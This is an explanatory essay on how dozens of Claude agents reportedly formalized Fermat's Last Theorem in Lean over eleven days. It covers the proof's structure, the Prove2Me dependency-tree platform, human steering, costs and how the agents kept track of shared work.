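# Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence of what AI agents can do alone over long periods

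## What was formalized, and why does it bear on what AI agents can do?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with help from a former student, Richard Taylor. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its language model Claude to rewrite the known proof so that a computer could check every step. Dozens of Claude agents did this in eleven days with little human direction, and Anthropic published the result on 4 September. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a shell and a file editor and acting on what they return.

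Number theorists learned almost nothing about the theorem from the formalization. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads the main human effort to formalize the proof, made this point in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post from the day of the announcement. He had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was sound, and most of his colleagues had been even surer. The August run interests him for what it shows about automatic formalization. It also bears on the broader question of how much connected work AI agents can complete by themselves.

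### A proof that people had already checked

A German prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908, drew 621 entries in its first year, all of them wrong. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, over three lectures. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it, first alone and then with Taylor. The corrected proof appeared in May 1995 and ran to 129 pages.

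The Claude agents therefore did not have to find the central idea of the proof. They followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor had published in 1995. Anthropic contrasts the run with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics. The formalization was still difficult, because a published proof leaves out most of what a computer needs to check it.

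### What formalization demands

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. For example, at the start of the argument, lecture notes from Stanford (2025) state that Fermat proved the case of exponent 4 and Euler that of exponent 3, and conclude that only prime exponents greater than 3 remain. A mathematician would accept that conclusion without further explanation, but it relies on a short proof, which Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* writes out.

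Suppose aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some n of at least 3. Every positive whole number either has an odd prime factor or is a power of 2. If n has an odd prime factor p, then n = kp for some k, and the equation can be written as (aᵏ)ᵖ + (bᵏ)ᵖ = (cᵏ)ᵖ, which is a counterexample with exponent p. For example, a counterexample with exponent 15 would give one with exponent 5, using the cubes of a, b and c. If n is a power of 2, it must be a multiple of 4 because it is at least 3, and the same rewriting gives a counterexample with exponent 4, which Fermat had ruled out. A formal version has to include each of these facts, even the rule for multiplying exponents and the fact that aᵏ is not zero when a is not.

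The Claude agents wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. In Lean, the hypothesis of the previous step becomes the line `∀ (p : ℕ), Nat.Prime p → Odd p → FermatLastTheoremFor p`, which means that for every natural number p, if p is prime and odd, then the theorem holds for exponent p. The conclusion is the full theorem. The next step in the Stanford notes is to make several harmless-looking assumptions about a, b and c, for example that b is even. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* puts these in a record with thirteen entries: three for the numbers, one for the exponent, and nine for facts that the author must prove about them.

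Most of Lean helps an author construct a proof. Its kernel, a small trusted core, checks each finished proof against the rules of logic and a few axioms. If an author leaves a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", Lean reports the proof as incomplete. An agent can therefore submit an attempt and learn whether the proof is valid as it works, without a mathematician having to read it. However, the kernel cannot check whether a definition captures the idea its author had in mind, only what follows from the definition as written.

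Anyone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean builds on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics already formalized in that language. Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate degree and parts of several master's courses. Without it, the work would start from the axioms, which Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* compares to explaining the proof to Diophantus, the ancient Greek mathematician, who would first have needed zero and the negative numbers. The proof begins roughly where Mathlib's material ends. The blueprint's early chapters use standard facts about elliptic curves, and it notes that Mathlib contained almost none of even these.

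### From a counterexample to a contradiction

The proof assumes a counterexample exists and derives a contradiction. Given aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ with p a prime of at least 5, it constructs the Frey curve, Y² = X(X − aᵖ)(X + bᵖ). This is an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve with a natural way to add two points and get a third.

The Frey curve has a very unusual discriminant, the number whose prime factors are the primes at which an elliptic curve degenerates. Lecture notes from MIT compute it as a small constant times (abc)²ᵖ, and discriminants are rarely so close to a perfect power. The rest of the proof uses several deep theorems to derive a contradiction from this property.

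The first, due to Barry Mazur, concerns the points on the Frey curve that give zero when p copies of the same point are added together. These points form a two-dimensional space, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle them. Mazur's work from the 1970s implies that this shuffling is irreducible, meaning that the symmetries map no smaller subspace to itself, apart from zero.

The next stage links the curve to a modular form, a highly symmetric type of function. It starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell, which matches the corresponding shuffling for the prime 3 with a modular form if the shuffling is irreducible. Wiles and Taylor then showed how to extend such a match from the prime 3 to the entire curve, a step known as modularity lifting. Where this approach fails for the prime 3, Wiles used the prime 5 instead. According to the same MIT notes, nobody expected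 a proof of modularity soon when the link between Frey's curve and Fermat's theorem emerged in the late 1980s.

A theorem of Kenneth Ribet finishes the argument. Each modular form has a level, a whole number that measures how complicated it is. Given the curve's unusual discriminant and Mazur's result, Ribet's theorem lets us replace the form with one of level 2 while preserving the match. No forms of the required kind exist at level 2, so neither the Frey curve nor the counterexample can exist.

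Wiles could cite Mazur, Langlands, Tunnell and Ribet in a journal, but a complete formalization has to prove their results, or at least the cases that the argument uses. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the agents proved only those cases. They could also draw on *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025), which had already covered the regular primes, including every odd prime below 37. This mattered because, by Buzzard's reading of the code, the agents' version of Mazur's argument works only from p = 17 upward.

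### How large the job looked

Before August 2026, the best guide to the size of the task was Buzzard's project. The EPSRC, a British public funder of research, gave it about £1 million over five years, from 2024 to September 2029. *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？* (张, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reported that Buzzard had at first estimated that translating Wiles's proof into Lean would take ten years.

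The funded goal was smaller than a full proof of the theorem. In the April 2026 talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) estimated that the whole proof takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages once every cited result is included, compared with about 150 pages for the two papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles. When Buzzard wrote the grant proposal in 2023, formalization projects typically covered a few hundred pages at most, so he proposed to "reduce the proof of FLT to the 1980s", that is, to prove the theorem assuming any result published by 31 December 1989, including Mazur's theorem. Even so, the blueprint for this first phase runs to 86 pages.

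The August run did not share the project's other aims. Buzzard promised the EPSRC new material for Mathlib and a document that would let people explore a modern version of the proof, along a route that Taylor had largely planned. Eleven days therefore can't be compared directly with five or ten years, because the agents proved theorems that the Imperial team had planned to assume, and the Imperial team is writing something for others to read and build on.

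Buzzard's forecast in his April talk is a better measure of how hard the job looked, since AI formalization was by then advancing quickly. Researchers at Meta had used 13,000 Claude agents to formalize a 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week, for about $100,000. Buzzard rejected the extrapolation that, at that pace, the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem would take three or four weeks. The textbook, like the other recent successes, needed only definitions that Mathlib already had or that fitted in a line or two of Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem needs objects that take a lot of work to define, such as automorphic forms and Shimura varieties. Buzzard had asked an AI system to define one of them, Hilbert modular forms. The first answer was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, by which time it seemed easier to do the work by hand.

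Buzzard ended the talk by saying he saw no path to formalizing the whole proof by 2029, and he set the field two challenges. One was to formalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof fills a 150-page paper. The other was to formalize the definition of certain spaces that classify higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The August run began four months after the talk and proved the case of Mazur's theorem needed for Fermat's Last Theorem.

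The forecast makes the run more informative than a surprise success on a little-studied problem would have been. As Buzzard had complained, companies choose targets that look impressive and that their tools can reach, but here he, a specialist, had identified the obstacle in advance and judged it too difficult. However, the agents avoided part of that obstacle by proving restricted versions of the great theorems and using definitions tailored to a single argument. Even so, the objects they still had to formalize were far beyond what the earlier projects could handle.

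### Length, steering and reliability

People often describe an achievement like this as long-horizon autonomy. The phrase combines three things: how long the work is, how far the agents do it without human direction, and how reliably they get it right. A system can have any one of these without the others. A gifted but careless assistant, for example, may need little direction and still produce work that somebody else has to redo. Even a program that searches for prime numbers for years, with no direction and no mistakes, is not something anybody would call a capable researcher. The question is what one success like the August run shows about each of the three.

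The length of a run can be measured in several ways. Elapsed time is the time on the clock from start to finish, however many agents work at once. If fifty agents run side by side for a day, they put in fifty agent-days of work, but the elapsed time is one day. Another measure is the number of output tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes, and the August run used about six billion of these. Neither figure measures how long any single agent sustained one line of thought. Eleven days of elapsed time could consist of a few very long efforts or of many thousands of short ones coordinated by a common plan, and these would be evidence of quite different abilities. Both figures also differ from a time horizon, which measures tasks by the working time a skilled person would need.

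The run involved very little steering, meaning human direction while it was under way. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. But people had contributed a great deal before the run began. They had supplied the published proof, all of Mathlib, and 106 files that the agents adapted from the Imperial project and from the work on regular primes. They had also built the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to work with other agents. The task also needed less supervision than most, because Lean checked the agents' work, which a manager or senior colleague would otherwise have had to do. An agent that can work unattended for days in Lean may not be able to do so in a field where nothing identifies its mistakes.

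The same feature makes reliability the hardest of the three to judge from the outcome. Since the kernel rejects invalid proofs, the correctness of the finished theorem depends on the agents and the checker together. The same result could come from agents that were nearly always right or from agents that were usually wrong and tried again. Distinguishing between them requires looking at the errors and what caught them. Reliability also includes whether another run would succeed. A single completed proof shows that success is possible, but not how often it would happen, and the first attempts at this theorem failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, until the team changed the harness.

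## What happened in the eleven days, and how much did people steer?

A small team at Anthropic started the run in the early hours of 7 August 2026, and the agents proved the last open statement at 10:00 pm on 17 August, a little under eleven days later. Anthropic later published a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Day 1 in the timeline is 7 August, and times are in US Eastern time.

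### From the launch to the last open statement

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that a group at Columbia University had built for formalization projects. Each theorem statement has its own card, which also holds the proof once the platform accepts one. An agent can prove a statement by relying on others that are still open. If it shows that statement A follows from statements B and C, the platform accepts the argument but marks A as proved only when B and C are proved too. A's status then changes automatically, and so does the status of any statement whose proof lacked only A. The date on which a major theorem was marked as proved is therefore the date on which the last missing piece of its proof was completed, and that piece could be a minor lemma.

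Fermat's Last Theorem, in its elementary form, went to the top of the tree of cards later on Day 1. The same day, the agents proved the existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, auxiliary primes that the modularity lifting step requires. By Day 2 they had proved about 2,100 theorems, including one case of a theorem by Mazur about points on elliptic curves and Wiles's method of switching from the prime 3 to the prime 5.

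At 9:40 pm on Day 5, the agents finished proving the irreducibility result for the Frey curve, which is the part of Mazur's work that the main argument needs. That morning, their shared plan had still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of that proof. Within twenty-five seconds of one another, three agents noticed that it was done, and one wrote that it was the milestone the whole day had been about.

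The number of proved theorems passed 10,000 on Day 6. It dipped on Day 7 because Anthropic's graph counts only the statements that the final theorem depends on, and the agents had changed which ones those were. On Day 8 they proved the central step of Ribet's argument, which switches a modular form from one level to another, although the rest of Ribet's theorem still depended on open statements. By Day 9 they had all sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which relates modular forms to the geometry of certain curves modulo a prime. Those steps still depended on one unfinished foundational result.

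The case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the argument needs was proved at 11:05 am on Day 11. At 10:00 pm an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the statements that depended on it changed to proved, including Ribet's theorem, the modularity lifting step and Fermat's Last Theorem.

These dates are a poor guide to difficulty because the agents worked on many branches at once. Mazur's part appears to have taken five days and Ribet's eleven, but the agents had finished pieces of Ribet's theorem well before the end. The dates do show that the agents kept making progress. If the count on Day 6 was close to 10,000, they proved nearly two-thirds of the theorems in the last five days, so they did not slow down as the project grew.

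At 10:25 pm a person on the team asked in the group chat, with some excitement, whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent decided to keep its answer short and careful. It replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", because the platform had checked each card separately. The team recompiled all the cards outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project the day after.

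### How much the agents produced

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. Those proofs contain another 533,000 or so supporting lemmas, about eighteen for each theorem. The whole proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without software-generated boilerplate. Mathlib, which took a large community years to write, is less than a fifth of that size.

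Fewer than 3% of the proved theorems went unused, but this figure doesn't measure all the wasted effort, because an abandoned approach often leaves no proved theorem behind. For example, in the early hours of Day 9, an agent found what it called a beautiful route to a lemma about symmetries of an annulus. It then saw that the route needed an exact way of counting zeros that nobody had formalized, and it went back to its earlier plan.

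Anthropic reports that the agents wrote six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. A line of Lean rarely takes more than a few dozen tokens, so the great majority of the output must have gone into reasoning, messages and discarded attempts.

These totals also suggest that the run consisted of many shorter efforts rather than a few very long ones. The average theorem took about 200,000 output tokens and ended up as some 360 lines of Lean, excluding boilerplate. The largest single effort in Anthropic's excerpts is a proof of 7,300 lines, about twenty times the average, which the platform accepted at the first attempt on Day 10. The step it belonged to took two hours and sixteen minutes. The agent said it went that quickly mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise".

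So at least one agent could use its own work from two days earlier for a new purpose, whether it remembered that work or found it in its notes. This is evidence of continuity over days, though a looser kind than working on one problem for two days without a break. Some theorems may also have occupied an agent for far longer than the average or the excerpts show.

### One model, many agents

News reports often gave a simpler version of these events. The German science magazine Spektrum, for example, reported that an AI model had apparently formalized the theorem in only eleven days. This is true in the sense that all the agents ran on the same general-purpose model, an internal Anthropic research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which the company sells. But the wording could easily mislead readers into thinking that one system worked alone on one problem for eleven days.

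Anthropic gives the number of agents only as "dozens". Fifty agents working throughout the eleven days would have put in about 550 agent-days, or a year and a half of continuous work. Buzzard, writing on Xena, called them "some kind of AI swarm", which is more accurate than describing a lone prover. DAPLab (2026), from the Columbia laboratory behind the Prove2Me platform, argues that a proof of this scale is too large and interconnected for any single agent, and reports that earlier attempts without Prove2Me failed. DAPLab has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic also reports those failures.

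Anthropic's later account of the August run describes Claude as working less autonomously than its first account did. The September announcement said Claude worked "largely autonomously". In November, after Anthropic staff had repeated the proof with a different setup, Martin (2026) wrote in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the August work relied on Prove2Me and on "direction from a researcher", and that it took "a researcher and dozens of agents" eleven days.

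The two descriptions can both be accurate. They also served different purposes, since the news in September was how much the agents had done by themselves, and in November it was that a newer team could manage without the researcher. Still, directing the work is a bigger role than occasionally commenting on it.

### What people did during the run

The researcher was Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and whose group at Columbia built Prove2Me. Peng wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress on the theorem, and Claude got further than he expected. Anthropic says human mathematical input was limited to occasional high-level instructions from Peng, and quotes two: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

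The Next Web's report on the announcement, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, has a section headed "Human input was two sentences". That goes beyond what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic gives the two sentences as examples of occasional instructions and does not say how many others there were.

Neither instruction explains how to prove anything. The one about Mazur's theorem sets a priority, and a manager who knew only the outline of the plan could have given it. The one about Jacobians is more specific, because Peng was pointing to something that two of the proof's deepest parts would need. The Jacobian of a curve is a higher-dimensional space, made from the curve, whose points can be added together. A scheme is the modern algebraic version of such a space, and it still makes sense modulo a prime. Mazur's argument and Ribet's both study Jacobians of modular curves as schemes.

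It is hard to know how much this instruction helped. Its seven words might have saved the agents days if they had been neglecting the Jacobian, but changed nothing if it was already near the top of their plan. A short message can help a lot when the sender sees which part of a project is holding up the rest, and seeing that is a large part of a research supervisor's job. But Peng is not a specialist in this mathematics. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the platform, lists him at Columbia's Graduate School of Business. It seems unlikely that he was giving the agents ideas from number theory.

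At least one other person read the agents' work while the run was under way. At 2:51 am on Day 6, about five hours after the agents had finished Mazur's part, one of them took up a human reviewer's remark that the proof did not follow the 1978 argument usually cited for the Frey curve. The agent reread the finished statements and concluded that the reviewer was right, and that the proof followed an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper.

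This remark was more mathematical than either of Peng's instructions, but it came too late to help with the theorem it concerned. It also suggests that nobody had told the agents which of Mazur's arguments to use. If someone had, a reviewer would have had little reason to point out afterwards which one they used, and an agent would have had little reason to reconstruct it from the finished statements.

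The agents also did a job that Prove2Me normally gives to people. Chen and colleagues write that a person usually has to confirm the goal, the definitions it uses and the main milestones one by one before the agents begin. This guards against a statement that is formally correct but does not mean what its author intended. In the August run, agents wrote the statements below the one-line goal and usually checked one another's before starting on a proof.

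People could follow the run closely even when they were not directing it. The agents sent them written updates, one of which covers developments "this hour", and on Day 11 an agent reported its own mistake as "one correction I owe you". A team that receives reports this often can step in if the work goes wrong, so the agents were much less independent of supervision than they were in doing the mathematics. But the agents did not wait for replies. Anthropic's excerpts show them working between two and four in the morning on five of the nights, so they could evidently carry on for hours without instructions.

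### What the agents started with

Most of the human contribution came before the run. The agents took their route to the proof from Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 154-page account, and they could consult the original papers for the theorems it relies on.

Some of this literature reached the agents through the model's training. On the evening of Day 5, an agent checking the Taylor–Wiles step tried to remember why the prime 5 needs special care. It went through theorem numbers and page references from several papers, marking many of them with question marks. Eventually it recalled that a certain cohomology group, which would ideally be zero for the argument, is not zero for the prime 5, and it worked out why this does no harm. A specialist with a good memory might have reasoned similarly. The episode shows that the agent could repair a half-remembered argument, not just copy one. It also shows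 that much of the human input was already in the model when the run began, so counting messages or files would miss it.

The agents adapted only 106 of the finished proof's 60,474 files from the Imperial project and the work on regular primes, but these files matter more than their number suggests. The opening reduction follows the Imperial project's blueprint. In an assessment written about two weeks after the run, Claude also said that parts of the code for Taylor–Wiles patching, the central technique in modularity lifting, came from the Imperial files. Modularity lifting was one of the two parts that the agents finished last.

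Failed attempts by other agents before the August run also gave it a head start. They contributed about 7% of the final proof's roughly 735,000 lines, excluding boilerplate. The eleven days don't include the time those attempts took.

The agents did more than copy, but they had help with the decisions that are usually hardest to make without supervision. They knew from the start that the theorem was true, which intermediate results would lead to it, and that each of those results had a proof. An agent that got stuck could reasonably assume that the problem was solvable. Researchers working on an open problem have no such assurance, and they spend much of their time deciding whether to continue with an approach.

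### What the run cost

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for that model. At this price, the six billion output tokens alone would cost $240,000, or about $8 for each theorem in the final proof.

The model used in August was closer to Fable 5.1, which cost $50 per million tokens. At that price the total comes to $300,000, which is also The Next Web's figure. The Next Web called it an illustration rather than the actual cost, since Anthropic does not pay its own customer prices and can run its models for less.

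Input tokens, the text that the model reads, cost extra. They include files, instructions and the results of the model's own actions. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has to reprocess its earlier work at each one, so it usually reads far more than it writes. Much of this repeated text comes from a cache, a store of material the model has processed recently. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million ordinary input tokens but only $0.20 per million cached ones.

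If the agents read ten times as much as they wrote, they read 60 billion tokens. At Fable 5.2 prices, this would add $12,000 if all of those tokens came from the cache and $480,000 if none did. The true ratio could well be higher than ten. Other costs include the computers that compiled every attempted proof, the failed attempts, and the salaries of the people who built the harness and watched the run.

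On Xena, Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. Even at the higher price, the output tokens cost less than a third of the grant, since a pound is worth more than a dollar. The run cost more than the grant only if everything else cost more than twice as much as the output tokens. That is possible, but there aren't enough public figures to tell.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the grant, which has aims beyond the proof, and the agents' proof used some of the Imperial project's work. The estimate does establish the scale of the expense. Specialists had expected the formalization to take years, and its tokens would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at public prices, plus an unknown amount for input. A well-funded research group could afford that.

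### What full logs would add

Anthropic has published the entire proof on GitHub, with documents describing how the team checked it and where its results are weaker than the general theorems. Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the proof, as Buzzard did. The timeline includes a graph of the number of theorems proved and a few dozen excerpts from the agents' reasoning and written updates.

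The excerpts are much less useful for measuring how much people steered. Claude chose most of them, looking for important moments and notable reactions, so routine exchanges with people were unlikely to be included. Anthropic replaced the agents' working names and cut some passages short. It also removed the agents' notes from the code before release because the notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Peng's two instructions are the only things people said to the agents during the run that Anthropic quotes. It only summarizes the reviewer's remark and the question in the team's chat.

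Full logs would show how many messages people sent, and when. If there were thirty, evenly spaced, the agents received one about every nine hours. If all thirty came in the first three days, the agents then worked for about a week without any. The second case would show much more independence. The longest gap between messages that affected the work would therefore measure unsteered work better than the full eleven days, which is only an upper limit.

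Dates would also help readers judge what the instructions achieved. Peng asked for Mazur's theorem to be finished soon, and on Day 5 an agent described the theorem as the day's milestone. The agents may have concentrated on it because he asked them to, or they may have already made it their target. He may also have sent the message on a different day. Readers could tell which happened if they had the date of his message and the agents' plans from before and after it.

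Logs would also record practical help. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics, but they could still have restarted a stalled agent, freed up disk space or fixed a broken connection. Martin reports that before the November run, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. If the August team had to do similar work, the agents needed people to keep them running even when they needed no advice.

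Even complete logs could not show what the agents would have done without Peng's instructions. To find out, somebody would have to run the agents again with no researcher directing them, as Anthropic did in November.

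## How did dozens of agents keep track of one proof?

The first attempts to formalize the theorem failed because the agents lost track of which statements they had proved, which were still open and which agent was working on what. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, which kept that information in one place outside the agents.

### The attempts that failed

Anthropic does not date the failed attempts, but its documents place them before the eleven days. According to the announcement, the effort succeeded once the team switched to Prove2Me, and Anthropic's timeline shows the agents working on Prove2Me, with a new harness, from Day 1.

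The failed attempts supplied 7% of the final proof, equivalent to about 2,000 theorems at the proof's average length per theorem. This material may account for some of the run's fast start, with about 2,100 theorems by Day 2, though Anthropic doesn't say when the older lines were added.

Lean accepted those lines, so the earlier agents could evidently prove many theorems, but they couldn't join the results into one argument.

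### Why long work outgrows one agent

Apart from what it learned in training, a language model can use only the text in its context window, which has a fixed size limit. An agent's instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier reasoning all have to fit there. In the August run, the agents wrote 6,000 times as much text as a window of a million tokens would hold.

The usual remedy is for the agent to write summaries or notes and carry on from those. But a summary leaves things out, and later summaries based on it leave out more. If a summary omits why an approach failed, the agent may try the same approach again a day later. Anthropic calls this problem "memory degradation".

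Notes also go out of date, especially when dozens of agents are changing the same project. On Day 5, the shared plan still had an old estimate for the rest of Mazur's theorem until about 3:30 pm, although one of the agents had given a shorter one earlier in the day. An old estimate does little harm, but an old note that a lemma is still open can lead an agent to prove it again. Chen and colleagues, who built Prove2Me, say that agents duplicated work this way in the early attempts.

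Even agents that prove one theorem at a time need help with memory. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) lists context management, library search and repeated refinement of a proof among the core features that leading systems share. Formalizing a long text is harder because a single accepted proof is no longer enough. In *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, a summer school lecture, Stoskopf (2026) describes a division of labor for keeping a model working for hours or days. The model proposes steps, the harness around it handles memory and search, and the proof assistant verifies them.

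According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published during the August run, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Prove2Me lets agents treat one another mostly as tools. An agent that needs a lemma can post the statement and later use the proof, without negotiating with its author or even knowing which agent that was.

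### How a card becomes proved

An agent begins by posting a statement as a card. The card contains a description in ordinary mathematical language, a list of the definitions and libraries it needs, and the statement in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go. The platform compiles the card, which confirms that the statement is valid Lean but not that it is true. Nobody can edit the card after that, so if the statement turns out to be wrong, an agent has to post a new one.

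Review by other agents usually came next in the August run and could involve a fair amount of mathematics. Early on Day 2, for example, an agent reviewed statements about points of order 19 on elliptic curves. It checked by hand that a formula sent one curve to another, then went through the rational points on the second curve.

An agent can then prove the card's statement outright, in a file whose final theorem matches the card exactly and which contains no placeholders or new axioms, or disprove it by proving its negation. For a large theorem, it is often most useful to split the work by deriving the theorem from other cards, which may still be open. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch, but it is a complete proof that the theorem holds if the statements on those cards do.

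The platform checks a proof-sketch against only the statements it imports, known as its children, and the parent's status then depends on theirs.

An agent can finish the argument for a major theorem while all the results it depends on are still unproved. The agents could therefore build the proof from the final theorem down and from the basic results up at the same time.

### A worked example with seven cards

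The opening step of the proof, which reduces Fermat's Last Theorem to a few types of exponent, is a convenient example of a small tree. Suppose an agent forgets about powers of 2 and posts the six cards below. "Solutions" means positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

| Card | Statement | Children | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No solutions for any n above 2 | Odd primes, Factor, Multiples | Blocked |
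| Odd primes | No solutions when n is an odd prime | Three, Larger primes | Blocked |
| Three | No solutions when n is 3 | None | Ready |
| Larger primes | No solutions when n is a prime of at least 5 | None | Ready |
| Factor | Every whole number above 2 has an odd prime factor | None | Ready |
| Multiples | If an exponent has no solutions, neither does any multiple of it | None | Ready |

The two blocked cards already have proof-sketches. The sketch for Goal takes any n above 2, uses Factor to find an odd prime that divides it, uses Odd primes to rule out solutions for that prime, and uses Multiples to rule them out for n. Lean accepts this argument. Four agents can now take the four ready cards without needing to open each other's files.

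Suppose an agent proves Multiples first. Goal stays blocked because its other two children are still open. Meanwhile, the agent working on Factor tries some small numbers, notices that 4 has no odd prime factor, and submits a disproof. The proof-sketch for Goal is still logically valid, but it is now useless because one of the statements it relies on is false.

Nobody can edit Factor, so an agent posts a corrected card stating that every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. This shows that a card for exponent 4 was also missing. A new proof-sketch for Goal uses both cards, along with Odd primes and Multiples. The tree now has seven cards in use, and the disproved one no longer matters. The proof of Multiples is unaffected, and the agents working on Three and Larger primes don't need to know about the error.

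Once the agents have proved Three and the two new cards, only Larger primes is left. A proof of it completes Odd primes and then Goal. (In the real proof, nearly all of the 29,511 theorems serve to establish what Larger primes states.)

Catching a false card early matters because any statement follows logically from a false one. An agent could reduce a very hard theorem to a false lemma without noticing, and the tree would then show the theorem as almost finished. The platform would never mark the theorem as proved that way, but the agents would be using a misleading tree to plan their work.

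Chen and colleagues describe a case from their project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a computer science problem that Hao Huang solved in 2019. One agent built a proof-sketch on a statement that another agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, which completed the whole branch. In the August run, agents repaired a false statement on Day 9 and finished the branch above it in less than three hours.

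The tree also has to exclude circular arguments. Goal covers every exponent above 2, so Odd primes follows from it in one line. An agent could submit that line as a proof of Odd primes, and Lean would accept it. But if Goal and Odd primes depended on each other, neither would be proved, so the dependency graph, the map of which statements rest on which others, must contain no loops. The later recheck of the whole proof included a test for them.

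### Compiling one card at a time

Prove2Me keeps a theorem's statement and its proof in separate files. If agents instead fill in the gaps in shared, ordinary Lean files, changing one file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof changed. Agents working on the same files also interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues say that earlier large projects handled this by sending all changes through a single queue, which became their main bottleneck.

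With separate files, the proof of Goal imports only the statement of Multiples, so an agent can replace the proof of Multiples with a better one and Lean does not need to recheck Goal.

The compile time of the finished proof shows how much time this saves. Anthropic reports that compiling the whole proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard, also using 96 cores, reported on Xena that it took nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib. Such a machine could compile the full proof about 45 times in eleven days, but the platform had to check more than 30,000 accepted proofs, as well as the rejected ones. The full build averages at most about 70 seconds of one core's time per theorem.

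With a shared set of files, the dozens of agents submitting work around the clock would have had to wait for one another far more often. A change to a basic definition would have required rebuilding almost everything, though a change to a file that few others depend on would have affected little.

The separation also leads to duplication, because agents can import another agent's card but not a supporting lemma from inside the card's proof. In an assessment of the finished work, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement in another proof file word for word. About a fifth of the lines were copies, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

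The platform prevented much of the duplication of large results, but agents still duplicated many small ones. This was probably sensible for agents trying to work quickly, because copying a short lemma takes less effort than posting it as a card and waiting for a review. However, it made the finished proof larger than necessary.

### Finding what already exists

An agent can reuse a theorem only if it can find it, and searching Lean code directly is unreliable. For example, an author can write that n is even as `Even n`, `2 ∣ n` or `n % 2 = 0`, and an agent that searches for one form may miss a theorem that uses another. Prove2Me therefore requires a plain-language description with every statement and searches those descriptions. Its instructions tell agents to search before they post anything new.

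Search helps less when several agents formalize the same lemma at once. They may choose slightly different definitions, and their theorems may then not fit together. To avoid this, Prove2Me uses milestones, which are important intermediate statements that each have one agreed formal version. Anthropic's published plan for the August run groups milestones of this kind under the proof's three core theorems.

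The excerpts from the run include some clear cases of agents reusing earlier work. On Day 10 an agent had considered one statement, about the coefficients of certain power series, a fairly large obstacle. A reviewing agent suggested an easier route, and the first agent confirmed on the platform that the statement would follow in a few lines from two lemmas already proved, plus a construction from that afternoon. The idea came from the reviewer rather than from a search, but the shared record made it quick to confirm. On Day 11 another step was easier than an agent had estimated, partly because other agents had already proved a card it needed.

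### What the graph left to the agents

The dependency graph shows which cards are ready, but not how hard they are. The agents had to estimate that themselves, and their estimates could be far off. On Day 4 an agent checked a lemma that another had rated at a few days' work and found that the proof needed Ribet's level lowering, which the project rated at months. On Day 10, by contrast, a step rated at weeks took a little over two hours. An agent choosing from the ready cards could therefore easily have picked one as hard as anything in the proof.

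The harness was partly responsible for dividing work among the agents. Anthropic describes it as a multi-agent harness based on Claude Code, its software for running Claude as a coding agent, and has published little else about it. The excerpts suggest a fairly stable team, more organized than a pool of identical workers taking tasks from a list. Some agents wrote proofs and others reviewed statements. They had working names, passed hard steps to one another and referred to their own work from previous days.

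Agents still settled questions of fact by checking the platform. At 10:04 pm on Day 11, an agent noticed that the last card below the final theorem was now proved, although its own survey of the tree had shown that card as open a few minutes earlier. It told itself not to jump to conclusions and queried both cards directly. Several other agents also checked the final theorem's status themselves that evening instead of relying on a colleague's message.

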